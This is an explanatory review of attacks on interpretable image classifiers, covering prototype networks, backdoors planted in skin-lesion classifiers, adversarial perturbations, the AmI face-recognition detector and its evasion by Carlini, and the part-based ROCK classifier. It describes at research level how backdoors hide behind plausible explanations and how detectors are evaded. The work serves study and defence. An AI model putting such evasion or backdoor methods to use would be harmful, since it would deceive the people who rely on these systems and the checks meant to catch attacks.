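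The new weights in the last layer probably help too. A bird's distances from 2,000 stored lists may be enough to place it among 200 species even if none of the lists comes from a bird, just as a navigator can work out a ship's position from its distances to a few lighthouses, whatever they look like. Baniecki and Biecek found that accuracy fell as they replaced more prototypes, and they call for research that separates the effect of similarity from that of the weights.

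The explanations with car parts are as faithful as the ones with birds, because the altered network compares the auklet's eye with a headlight and uses the result in its answer. But they are much less plausible. If the headlight were another auklet's eye, the same kind of calculation would look like sound reasoning, and most readers would assume that the network had recognised an eye. High accuracy doesn't support that assumption, because the networks with car prototypes are accurate too.

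This doesn't make the original prototypes arbitrary. Among pictures of birds, a prototype's closest matches may still all be wings, as they mostly are in PIP-Net. But a person has to check this by looking at many matches, because a high similarity score for a single pair of patches is not enough.

### Displayed parts that hide the cause

A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that changes a network's answer when a certain mark appears in the picture. Baniecki and Biecek planted backdoors in PIP-Nets that classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. They wanted to know whether the displayed parts would reveal the mark.

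The displayed parts often didn't reveal the mark's influence. In one version of the experiment, the mark changed the answer for 82 to 91% of the pictures, depending on the base network, while the displayed parts stayed much the same. In the other version, it changed the answer for 89 to 97%, and the network displayed different parts that seemed to support the wrong diagnosis. A doctor would then see apparently good evidence for an answer that came from a mark in the corner. The attack didn't always work, and in some pictures the network highlighted the mark itself.

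Measuring ordinary accuracy or reviewing the prototypes would not have exposed the backdoor. Accuracy on the skin pictures fell by at most 4.8 points, and hardly at all in the network that was easiest to attack. The patches that illustrate the prototypes come from pictures without the mark, so they look normal.

PIP-Net's ability to decline to answer didn't help much either. Nauta and colleagues tested a network trained on cats and dogs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the pet pictures as familiar, it accepted only 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures. Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce such results with their medical networks, which accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never declined to answer.

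### A head on the stomach

An attacker can also mislead the reader by changing only the picture. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used adversarial perturbations that changed each pixel's brightness by at most 8 of 255 steps. In one of their examples, ProtoPNet correctly matched a bird's head with a stored head. After the change, it found an even better match for the stored head on the bird's stomach. It still named the right species, so checking only the predicted class would have missed the attack.

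Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this on 200 correctly classified pictures and tried to move each of the five strongest prototypes. At least one moved in 99.5% of the pictures with a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18, and in 93.0% with one built on ResNet-34. A move to any other location counted as a success, so some moves may have been short. Adversarial training reduced the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

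In their other experiment, which involved no attacker, they strongly compressed the pictures of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. They then trained ProtoPNets on the compressed and uncompressed pictures together. The networks classified 80 to 82% of the test pictures correctly when the same species were compressed, but only 45 to 50% when none were. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression as a clue to the species. The explanations still consisted of matching bird parts, with nothing to indicate that compression mattered. The same could happen with medical pictures if two hospitals save their files differently.

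As a simple remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training pictures, regardless of species. Accuracy on uncompressed pictures rose to between 76 and 78%, and the similarities became more stable, although compression still affected them somewhat.

### Boxes in the wrong place

ProtoPNet marks the matching part of a picture with a box around the highest similarities. Because of context leakage, the score may depend on pixels outside the box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test for this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They change only pixels outside the box of the picture's strongest prototype, choosing the changes that weaken the match most.

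Ma and colleagues ran this test on ProtoViT and several older networks, including TesNet and ProtoPool, which are variants of ProtoPNet. In the table, a location change of 0% means the box didn't move, and 100% means the old and new boxes don't overlap.

| Network | Change in box location | Loss of similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
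| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoViT | 21.7% | 2.9% | 85.4% | 82.8% |

ProtoPNet's similarity fell by almost a quarter, although nothing inside the box had changed. ProtoViT's fell much less, but its box moved almost as far as ProtoPNet's and further than TesNet's. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the problem can also affect ProtoViT.

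The low figure of 2.9% also doesn't show that ProtoViT's scores depend only on the displayed parts, because the test limits how much each pixel can change and so leaves most of the information in the surroundings. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed the surroundings completely, ProtoViT identified hardly any birds.

Sacha and colleagues propose a change to training in which the network processes each picture twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's box masked, and is penalized if the similarities differ. They combine this with random masking of the training pictures and report that the boxes become more reliable in several existing designs. The boxes can also be wrong because of how a program draws them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) measures shifts in the displayed region separately from shifts in the similarities behind it.

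### Readers who believe wrong answers

People also make mistakes when they read these explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how people use explanations of bird classifications. They recruited 50 participants online for each study and showed them a photograph and an explanation without the names of the species. For ProtoPNet, the explanation was a set of pairs of matching patches. Participants rated how similar the patches looked and then judged whether the network's answer was correct.

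| Explanation | Correct answers believed | Wrong answers believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet heat map | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

ProtoTree is a prototype network that works like a decision tree, comparing an image with one prototype at a time. With all four kinds of explanation, people believed more than half of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already given. People believed the fewest wrong answers with ProtoPNet, but the share was still 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

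By these figures, a convincing explanation should add little to a reader's confidence. If ProtoPNet classifies 80% of birds correctly and a participant finds one of its explanations convincing, the probability that the answer is right rises only to (0.80 × 0.732) / (0.80 × 0.732 + 0.20 × 0.536), or 85%.

People did somewhat better when they could compare explanations. Kim and colleagues showed participants four possible answers, each with an explanation, and asked which answer was correct. For birds that the network had classified correctly, participants chose the right answer 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, compared with 25% for guessing. With Grad-CAM heat maps, they chose it 71.2% of the time, but they did no better than guessing when the network's answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues don't give a corresponding result for ProtoPNet.

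For ProtoTree, the participants' similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlation was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The car prototypes depend on the same mismatch between human and network similarity, but nobody had tampered with the networks in this study. The participants weren't bird experts, and experts might notice more of the bad matches. But Kim and colleagues had also simplified the explanations, because participants in pilot studies found ProtoPNet's full version too complicated, with its ten prototypes, heat maps, scores and weights for each species.

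### What an attacker needs

The attacks require different kinds of access. Replacing prototypes requires the ability to edit the finished network, and planting a backdoor requires influence over its training. Baniecki and Biecek assume full access to the network and its data. The perturbations by Hoffmann and colleagues require access to the network's gradients, but not the ability to change the network. Someone who can only submit photographs to a well-protected system could not carry out any of these attacks as described.

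This matters most for the backdoors, which are less of a risk to a hospital that trains its own network on its own pictures than to one that downloads a finished network. It matters less for the prototype replacement, which shows something about similarity scores even if nobody ever attacks a bird classifier. Anyone who looked at the prototypes would notice car parts, but an attacker who used unfamiliar birds would be harder to catch. PIP-Net avoids this attack because it has no projection step. The compression experiment and the studies of readers involved no attacker.

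### Concept bottleneck models

Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for uses where security matters. These models predict named properties, such as "yellow wing", before they predict the class. Originally, they learned each property from labels that people had added to the training pictures, and the property's name comes from those labels. The reader of a ProtoPNet, by contrast, has to guess from a patch whether the prototype stands for a wing, a colour or a pattern of stripes.

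There are no stored patches to replace, so the car experiment doesn't apply. A backdoor should also be easier to notice, because a reader can compare "yellow wing" with the bird in the photograph. Baniecki and Biecek tested neither claim, since they attacked only ProtoViT and PIP-Net. They expect an attacker would need more sophisticated methods, for example against newer versions that generate their list of concepts automatically instead of using human labels.

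The named concepts a model learns can also fail to match the real properties, as they did in earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite. Since the parts of a bird often share a colour, a model could predict "yellow wing" from a yellow head.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) tries to connect each concept with the right place in the picture. At 66% of the points that people had labelled as a part of a bird, the model's ten best-matching concepts included one that named that part. Allowing ten concepts makes the test lenient, but some of the failures may be harmless, because a concept such as "brown silky fur" can describe a place correctly without naming the part.

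### Newer part-prototype designs

Several recent designs try to make the prototypes easier to understand. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that earlier networks tend to store the same few things repeatedly, and they propose a different way to learn prototypes for distinct parts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) builds on PIP-Net and addresses prototypes that mix concepts, such as throats and heads of different colours. PIP-Net's average of 93% evidently still allows some badly mixed prototypes. The paper's system, YoursProtoP, adjusts the prototypes interactively to suit the user. Baniecki and Biecek also mention a 2025 design that separates colour from other visual features, which would have made the match between blue feathers and blue paint easier to interpret.

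Tomczyk and colleagues' IsoPartFormer deals with the misplaced boxes by scoring each part from its own patches. It compares the part with a learned prototype for the same part of each species:

score = s × (part's share of the bird) × (cosine similarity − 1)

The scale s is learned in training. A perfect match scores zero and anything less scores below zero. To make the scores readable, Tomczyk and colleagues subtract the average score of the next three species. Suppose s is 20 and the wing covers 30% of the bird. If the wing's similarity is 0.9 for the predicted species and 0.6 for each of the other three, the scores are −0.6 and −2.4, so the wing adds 1.8 to the predicted species' lead. A beak that matches all four species equally well adds nothing, whereas such a beak got the highest score in PEEB's list.

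This tells a reader how much the wing mattered. But the similarity score only compares two lists of numbers, and it could reflect the wing's colour, its stripes or traces of JPEG compression. A written description wouldn't necessarily show which. According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, a description from a separate language model shows only what that model finds in the patch. The review suggests changing one property of the picture at a time and checking whether the prototype still responds. If a blue wing keeps its score after being recoloured red, the match didn't depend on the blue.

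## AmI: detecting attacks on face recognition through eyes, nose and mouth

Changing one part of a picture and observing which neurons (units inside the network) respond can also help to detect attacks. Tao, Ma and colleagues tried this in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) with VGG-Face, a network that recognises more than 2,500 people from photographs. Their detector, AmI, finds neurons that respond to the eyes, nose or mouth, and uses them to check whether an identification depends on those parts. It reports only whether it raised an alarm, not a score for each part. No alarm is supposed to mean that the network recognised the person by visible features.

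In one example from Tao and colleagues, VGG-Face correctly identifies a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher. After an adversarial perturbation that people can hardly see, it identifies her as the actor A. J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth still look the same, so Tao and colleagues infer that the new identification comes from neurons that respond to patterns people don't perceive. They argue that a correct identification rests on features such as the colour of the eyes and the shape of the nose. If so, strengthening the neurons for those features and weakening the rest should preserve a correct identification and change a false one.

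### Finding the nose neurons

A program outlines the features in ten photographs, and people label the outlines. The code published by Tao and colleagues covers the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. To find the nose neurons, they replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and compute how much each neuron responds:

change = |value for the original face − value for the altered face|

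Neurons that change more than the median for their layer are candidates, but many of them also respond to other things, such as skin colour. To find those that respond mainly to the nose, the researchers paste the original nose onto other people's faces and keep only the candidates that now change no more than the median. A majority vote across the ten photographs then leaves fewer than 20 neurons per part in any layer.

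A neuron labeled "nose" can respond to more than the nose. In most layers, each of these neurons is a filter that the network applies across the whole picture, so strengthening it also strengthens its response to the hair and the background. In one layer, for example, a single neuron has values at 28 by 28 positions. Some neurons also belong to several parts. One neuron in the first layer counts for all four parts, and three neurons in another early layer count for both eyes and the nose.

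Tao and colleagues say they swap noses instead of blanking them out because blanking would find neurons that respond to whether there is a nose at all, which doesn't help to tell people apart. But their check of the neurons also tests whether a nose is present. A small classifier used the nose neurons to decide whether a picture contained a nose, and it was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for a classifier that used one of the network's last layers. For the mouth, the figures were 99.0% and 85.5%. These neurons would make good presence scores, but the check doesn't show that they distinguish one person's nose from another's.

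Other studies also found that neurons match features unevenly. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) reports neurons that respond selectively to attributes such as baldness or grey hair, but only weakly to blond or brown hair. *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding* (2021) found most of the information about an attribute in a few neurons, but suggests that it spreads out in the last layers, where neurons may begin to specialise in identities. AmI likewise found few part neurons near the end of VGG-Face.

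### The second network

AmI runs each photograph through the original network and an altered copy of it. The copy has the same weights, but AmI multiplies the value of every part neuron by

1.15 + 1 − e^(−z/β)

Here z is how many standard deviations the value lies above the lowest one, and β is a setting with a default of 60. The multiplier is always between 1.15 and 2.15, and a smaller β makes it larger. If z is 3, the multiplier is 1.20 with a β of 60, 1.46 with a β of 8 and 1.60 with a β of 5. AmI repeats this layer by layer, so the effects build up.

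AmI also weakens other neurons whose values exceed the average for the part neurons. Most of them change little, since a value three standard deviations above the average falls by only 3%. In some layers, AmI trims the edges off the other neurons' grids, for example from 28 by 28 values to 24 by 24, and stretches what remains back to the original size. If the two networks then classify the face as different people, AmI flags the photograph as an attack.

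### Detection and false alarms

Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack, with 100 altered photographs for each. Some attacks changed the whole picture slightly, and others added a conspicuous patch or a pair of glasses. AmI detected 94% of the attacks on average, ranging from 85% for the glasses to 100% in one test with slight changes. It also flagged 9.91% of unaltered photographs and 8.97% of 1,000 photographs from CelebA. Feature squeezing, another detection method, which compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the picture, detected 55% of the attacks and flagged 23.3% of the unaltered photographs.

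The researchers also tested incomplete versions of AmI. The table averages the detection rates over all their attacks.

| Version | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete AmI | 94% | 9.9% |
| Neurons chosen only by swapping parts | 95% | 20.4% |
| Neurons chosen only by preserving parts | 90% | 30.6% |
| Strengthening only | 58% | 2.3% |
| Weakening and trimming only | 89% | 7.9% |
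| Without the nose neurons | 93% | 27.4% |
| Without the mouth neurons | 91% | 21.0% |

Leaving out the nose neurons hardly affects detection but nearly triples the false alarms. Tao and colleagues take the steady detection rate as a sign of robustness. It may also mean that AmI doesn't detect attacks in the way they suppose. The nose neurons evidently help the altered network recognise ordinary faces, but disturbing the other neurons seems to be enough to disrupt most of these attacks, whether or not the nose neurons get extra weight.

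Strengthening alone detected only 8 to 19% of the patches and glasses. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2018 reviewers asked why. One possible reason is that the eye neurons respond to the glasses, which cover the eyes, so strengthening those neurons helps the attack.

A false-alarm rate of 9.91% is high if attacks are rare. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 photographs, AmI would flag 94 of the 100 attacks and about 9,900 of the 99,900 ordinary photographs, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

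### Carlini's 25 attempts

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concludes that it is not. Carlini chose a wrong name at random and, without taking AmI into account, altered the photograph until the original network gave that name with high confidence. Carlini then checked whether the altered network gave the same wrong name, and if it didn't, started again with another random name. This took a median of 25 attempts and eventually succeeded for every photograph. AmI detected none of the resulting attacks, although it flags almost 10% of ordinary photographs.

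This result is compatible with the 94% detection rate. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would catch about 97% of single attempts. Carlini kept only the attempts that AmI missed, so the 0% detection rate applies only to those. This is a fair test of a security system because an attacker needs only one success and can discard the failures.

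An attacker with a copy of both networks can make all the attempts on their own computer and submit only the one that works, but an attacker who has to submit each attempt to a live system will set off many alarms first. If the system locked the account after five alarms, the chance of getting through would be about 13%, assuming the same 2.7% chance of success for each attempt. Carlini expects that an adaptive attack would need far fewer attempts, but didn't build one, partly because AmI's code used Caffe, a software framework Carlini preferred to avoid.

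The attacker in this test also succeeds with any wrong name. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes obfuscation, where attackers want to avoid recognition, from impersonation, where they want the system to accept them as a particular person. Carlini's method is enough for obfuscation. Impersonation is probably harder, since *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that making a second network give one specific wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer.

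Carlini changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit that AmI's creators gave in a private exchange. This is a third of the usual limit in such research. It also doesn't cover every attack they tested, because their patches and glasses change some pixels much more. Carlini objects that their paper contains no threat model and makes no specific claim about robustness, so readers can't tell from it which attacks AmI should withstand.

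None of the three NeurIPS reviewers asked for a threat model or for an attack aimed at AmI, although Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already examined ten detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

### A different setting for each attack

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, tried to reproduce AmI's detection rates with the original code and data. With the default β of 60, they got much lower rates. They then adjusted β until the rates matched.

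| Attack | Published rate | Rate with β = 60 | β that gives the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| One step along the gradient | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Several smaller steps | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that these adjustments explain AmI's high detection rates. The exact matches don't show that Tao and colleagues used those values of β, because detection generally improves as β falls, so some value would match almost any published rate. They do show a practical problem, since a defender doesn't know which attack is coming and can't choose β to suit it.

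Tao and colleagues got the 9.91% and 8.97% false-alarm rates from separate tests on unaltered photographs, so Ma and Ye aren't quite right when they also claim that the team overlooked false alarms by testing only on attacks. But if AmI needs a different β for each attack, each β has its own false-alarm rate, and Tao and colleagues report only one rate for each collection of photographs.

Next, Ma and Ye used Carlini's code to make 6,705 altered photographs. With β at 60, both networks gave the same wrong name for three of them, so AmI missed those three, as Carlini had found. With β at 5, AmI caught all three. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023), which Ma withdrew nine days after posting it, had already reported that AmI, with a different setting, could detect Carlini's attack. The full results show that lowering β also has a drawback.

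| Original network | Altered network | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same answer | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Different answer (alarm) | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right answer (alarm) | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer (alarm) | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With β at 5, the original network still identified 5,385 of the photographs correctly, and AmI flagged 4,948 of them, or 92%. With β at 60, it flagged 10 of 4,251, or 0.2%. A detector that flagged 92% of all photographs at random would catch all three of the missed attacks 78% of the time, so an alarm with β at 5 is little evidence of an attack.

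The altered network's answers are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. If strengthening the part neurons brought out the visible face, the altered network should often name the right person after an attack. With β at 5, it never did so in 1,320 cases, and it correctly identified only 437 of all 6,705 photographs. It gives a different answer from the original network on nearly every photograph, which is why it also does so when the original is wrong.

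These figures have their own weaknesses. The two columns have different totals, which Ma and Ye don't clearly explain. If the 4,264 photographs are among the 6,705, AmI must still have flagged at least 3,814 of the 4,251 correct ones with β at 5, or 90%, so the comparison still holds. The photographs are also failed attacks rather than untouched pictures, so 92% isn't a false-alarm rate in the usual sense. Only 13 of the 4,264 deceived the original network, which is odd because Carlini's method is designed to deceive it every time. Perhaps the attack lost its effect when Ma and Ye tested the photographs in Caffe. If so, their results are weak evidence of how well a β of 5 would resist the attack as Carlini ran it.

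AmI sometimes gave different answers on different computers. In one case, the original network mistook person 2557 for person 0 on all three systems that Ma and Ye tried. On Linux with Caffe, the altered network made the same mistake, so AmI raised no alarm. On a Mac and on Windows, both with PyTorch, the altered network named person 2557 correctly, so AmI detected the attack. There were only a handful of such cases, but this sensitivity is plausible because, as *GraphRectify* (2026) points out, a detector that relies on internal values is tied to the network that produces them, and VGG-Face may differ slightly between the two frameworks.

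### Counting false alarms as failures

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proposes a stricter way to score detectors. A detector succeeds on a photograph only if it correctly identifies the unaltered version without raising an alarm, and flags or correctly identifies every altered version within the attacker's limit. A detector that always raises the alarm scores zero. The failure rate is at most the sum of the false alarms, the missed attacks and the network's ordinary errors. By the published figures, AmI's false alarms and misses add up to 16%. With Carlini's attacks, the misses alone reach 100%. With β at 5, the false alarms could also come close to 100% if the 92% carried over to ordinary photographs.

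Tramèr also proves that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier. If the detector withstands all changes up to a certain distance from the original photograph, the classifier withstands changes up to half that distance. When the detector rejects an altered picture, the classifier searches all pictures within the half distance of it until the detector accepts one, then uses the detector's answer for that picture. The search always succeeds because the original photograph is among the pictures searched. The answer is correct because all of those pictures are within the full distance of the original, where the detector makes no mistakes.

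The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof is useful for judging claims about detectors. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, 12 had published results that implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. AmI wasn't among them. As with AmI, the usual reason was that the designers had tested their detector on a fixed set of attacks and not on attacks designed to evade it.

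### Two networks with the same wrong answer

Agreement between the original and the altered network is weak evidence because the two share weights and receive the same altered picture. If the altered network picked one of 2,500 names at random, it would match the original's wrong name once in 2,500 attempts on average. Carlini's median implies a match about once in 37 attempts.

Whether AmI detects an attack also depends on the attack's strength. Suppose the wrong name leads the right one by 1 logit in the original network, and AmI's alterations shift the difference by 3 logits towards the right name. The altered network then gives the right name, and AmI raises the alarm. If the attacker continues until the lead in the original network is 10, the altered network still puts the wrong name ahead by 7, and AmI raises no alarm. One of the attacks by Tao and colleagues looks for the smallest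 change that works, which tends to leave a narrow lead. Carlini deliberately made the original network very confident in the wrong name.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves, under certain assumptions about the data, that some perturbations fool both of two accurate classifiers, even if their weights differ. To get past AmI, an attack must make both networks give the same wrong answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the wrong answers match, so it doesn't by itself predict Carlini's result.

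A deeper problem with the hypothesis is that the values of the nose neurons can change while the nose looks the same to people. Neurons respond to pixels, and an attacker can choose the pixels to target particular neurons. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016), published two years before AmI, uses VGG-Face and describes an attack that adjusts a photograph in small steps until its internal values are close to those of a photograph of someone else. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similar attack by Sabour and colleagues, who then reconstructed pictures from the internal values and found that they resembled the other image. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that even attacks aimed only at the answer usually move a picture's internal values closer to those of the wrong class.

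An attacker could therefore alter Isla Fisher's photograph so that the neurons for the eyes, nose and mouth take values close to those for A. J. Buckley's. Strengthening these neurons would then make the network favour Buckley more. Both networks would name him, and the identification would depend on the part neurons, as AmI requires. AmI can't check whether the nose neurons respond to the nose that people see.

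Heat maps have the same weakness. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) altered pictures so that a network gave a wrong answer of their choice while the heat map stayed close to the original. Across two networks and four kinds of heat map, the network gave the chosen answer for 96 to 100% of the pictures. They could also move the heat to a randomly placed patch and still get the wrong answer. They infer that a heat map only partly describes what the network does, so an attacker can control the map and the answer separately.

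They also adapted their attack to feature squeezing, which checks for disagreement much as AmI does. A version that blurs the picture slightly had detected about 99% of their altered pictures. They then included the blurred picture in the attack, so that the network gave the same wrong answer with and without the blur, and the detection rate fell to between 3 and 17%, depending on the kind of heat map.

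Such attacks can mislead people as well as detectors. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that explanations let an attacker do things that would otherwise be impossible, such as convincing an expert that a wrong classification is right. A border guard might doubt a wrong name, but is less likely to if the system also highlights the traveller's eyes and nose. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing several kinds of heat map together, because an attack on one kind rarely produces a convincing map of another. They add that an attacker might learn to control all of them at once.

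## ROCK and its successors: whether classifying by parts resists attack

AmI used part neurons to check the answers of an ordinary face classifier. A more thorough approach is to build the classifier out of parts, so that a picture counts as a bird only if the program finds a bird's head, body and wings in a sensible arrangement. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a classifier, called ROCK. The idea comes from a 1987 psychological theory that people recognise an object by dividing it into parts and noticing how the parts fit together. An attack can change the class, the parts that a reader sees, or both, so the class and the parts need separate tests.

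### Scoring a bird

ROCK's first stage is a segmentation network, which assigns each place in the picture to a part or to the background. It divides the picture into a 28 by 28 grid and, in each cell, applies a softmax over the background and all the parts of all the classes, treating a bird's head and a fish's head as different parts. The network learns from pictures in which people have outlined the parts.

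The second stage is a fixed calculation that ROCK repeats for every class. For "bird", it ignores the parts of other animals. A cell counts as background if the background is at least as probable as all the bird parts together, and otherwise it goes to the most probable bird part. ROCK keeps the largest connected area of each part and checks these areas against rules written by people. Birds have four rules: the head, wing, tail and foot should each touch the body. If two parts touch, ROCK adds up the probabilities in all their cells to get the rule's score. It then weights each rule by how often it holds in the training pictures:

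score(class) = sum of (weight × rule's score) over all the rules that hold

Suppose long grass hides a bird's feet. The body covers 60 cells with an average probability of 0.8, for a total of 48. The head covers 15 cells at 0.8 (12), the wing 30 at 0.7 (21) and the tail 10 at 0.6 (6). These numbers are made up, as are the weights.

| Rule | Weight | Rule's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
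| Head touches body | 0.35 | 12 + 48 = 60 | 21.00 |
| Wing touches body | 0.25 | 21 + 48 = 69 | 17.25 |
| Tail touches body | 0.25 | 6 + 48 = 54 | 13.50 |
| Foot touches body | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird | 1.00 | | 51.75 |

The head's total of 12 measures its presence and also grows with its size. The head itself adds only 12 × 0.35 = 4.2 to the class score, but without the head the first rule would fail and the bird would lose 21 points. Without the body, the bird would score zero.

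### How many parts an attacker has to change

Now suppose an attacker wants ROCK to classify the image as a fish. The three rules for fish are that the head, fin and tail should each touch the body. Let their weights be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Wherever the network detects a bird part, it also gives the matching fish part (a fin for a wing) a probability of 0.1, and the background gets even less. Attacking a part swaps the probabilities of its bird and fish versions.

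| Parts attacked | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 7.8 |
| Head | 48.1 | 12.0 |
| Head, wing and tail | 42.3 | 18.9 |
| Body | 16.1 | 49.8 |

The main reason to expect a part-based classifier to resist attack is that its rules combine parts. Putting a fish's head on a bird's body hardly helps the attacker, because the head rule for fish also requires a convincing fish's body. But every rule includes the body, so an attacker can fool the classifier by changing the body alone, though not by changing only the three other visible parts.

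The argument also assumes that changing several parts is harder than changing one. That might be true if a separate network processed each part from its own crop. But in ROCK, one network finds all the parts, so an attacker can calculate the gradient for every cell at once. The usual limit on an attack also applies to each pixel separately, so changing the body's pixels doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the head's.

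### ROCK's results

Li and colleagues tested ROCK on three datasets. Face-Body has 11,767 faces and the same number of bodies, and the task is to tell them apart. The face parts include the eyes, nose and mouth. Pascal-Part-C has 8,609 pictures in ten classes, such as birds, cats and buses. PartImageNet-C has 20,509 pictures in 125 classes, mostly animals.

The researchers designed five adaptive attacks. Four target the segmentation: one tries to cause any error, one to make it match the parts of another picture, one to label everything as background, and one to give every cell a random label. The fifth lowers the class score directly. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, using gradients from the most successful of their five.

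The table compares ROCK with an ordinary classifier built on the same network. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy on unaltered pictures, then the accuracy under AutoAttack. The limit is the largest change the attack may make to any pixel value, in units of 1/255.

| Pictures | Adversarial training | Limit | Ordinary network | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-Body | No | 2 | 99.9% / 18.7% | 100% / 43.3% |
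| Pascal-Part-C | No | 1 | 80.0% / 3.9% | 80.7% / 23.3% |
| PartImageNet-C | No | 1 | 66.3% / 4.8% | 66.7% / 9.2% |
| Pascal-Part-C | Yes | 8 | 72.4% / 25.1% | 73.4% / 31.7% |
| PartImageNet-C | Yes | 8 | 53.5% / 9.7% | 54.5% / 17.3% |

Without adversarial training, ROCK does better than the ordinary network but is still easy to defeat. On Pascal-Part-C, raising the attack's limit from one step to two reduces ROCK's accuracy from 23.3% to 5.7%. On Face-Body, its accuracy of 43.3% is worse than guessing.

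In adversarial training, a program makes new attacked pictures at every training step, searching for the small changes that most harm the current network. After this training, both kinds of network in the table withstand much larger changes but lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures. ROCK's lead of about seven percentage points was with an elaborate form of adversarial training, and it was less than 1.5 points on both collections with the basic form.

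Attacks seem to disrupt the parts ROCK displays more than the class it predicts. Li and colleagues show attacked pictures that ROCK still classified correctly, and describe their segmentations as "significantly disturbed", although some of the correct parts still touched each other. Someone who checked the outlines might therefore reject a correct classification. Li and colleagues don't measure how often the parts stayed correct.

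### A step that blocks the gradient

Some of ROCK's apparent robustness may come from the difficulty of attacking it properly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on ROCK, raise this objection in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*. ROCK's check of whether two parts touch gives a yes-or-no result. A tiny change to the picture usually leaves that result the same, so the gradient through this step is zero and provides no information an attack could use to separate the parts. Several earlier defences looked strong for the same reason until someone found a way around the step that blocked the gradient.

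The fifth attack gets around ROCK by lowering the probabilities of the parts, without taking the rule check into account. It doesn't search for the few cells where a thin strip of background would separate the head from the body. In the bird example, such a strip would lower the bird's score by 21 points while leaving almost the whole head in place.

In ROCK's own tests on Pascal-Part-C with a limit of two, a version that found parts but had no rules was 1.7% accurate under attack. Adding the rules raised this to 8.1%, and weighting them raised it to 8.6%. The rules may have made the classifier more robust, or they may only have hindered the attacks.

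Attacks that use only a model's answers don't need gradients, so they offer a partial check on whether ROCK's gradients are misleading. If the gradients were badly misleading, such an attack might do better than the attacks that use them. One of these attacks, RayS, did worse. Under the same limit, it left ROCK with an accuracy of 46.1%, compared with 8.6% for the best gradient attack. But RayS also left the ordinary network at 36.3%, while a gradient attack reduced it to zero, so RayS is too weak here to rule out misleading gradients.

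The choice of attack also matters after adversarial training. Li and colleagues trained ROCK against the random-label attack, and the best-trained version on Pascal-Part-C was 42.7% accurate under that attack but 32.6% accurate under the fifth. Testing only the attack used in training would have overstated ROCK's accuracy by about ten points, and a sixth attack might lower it further. The 2026 paper cites the general problem with blocked gradients, which makes overestimation plausible but doesn't show its size.

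### Two-stage part models

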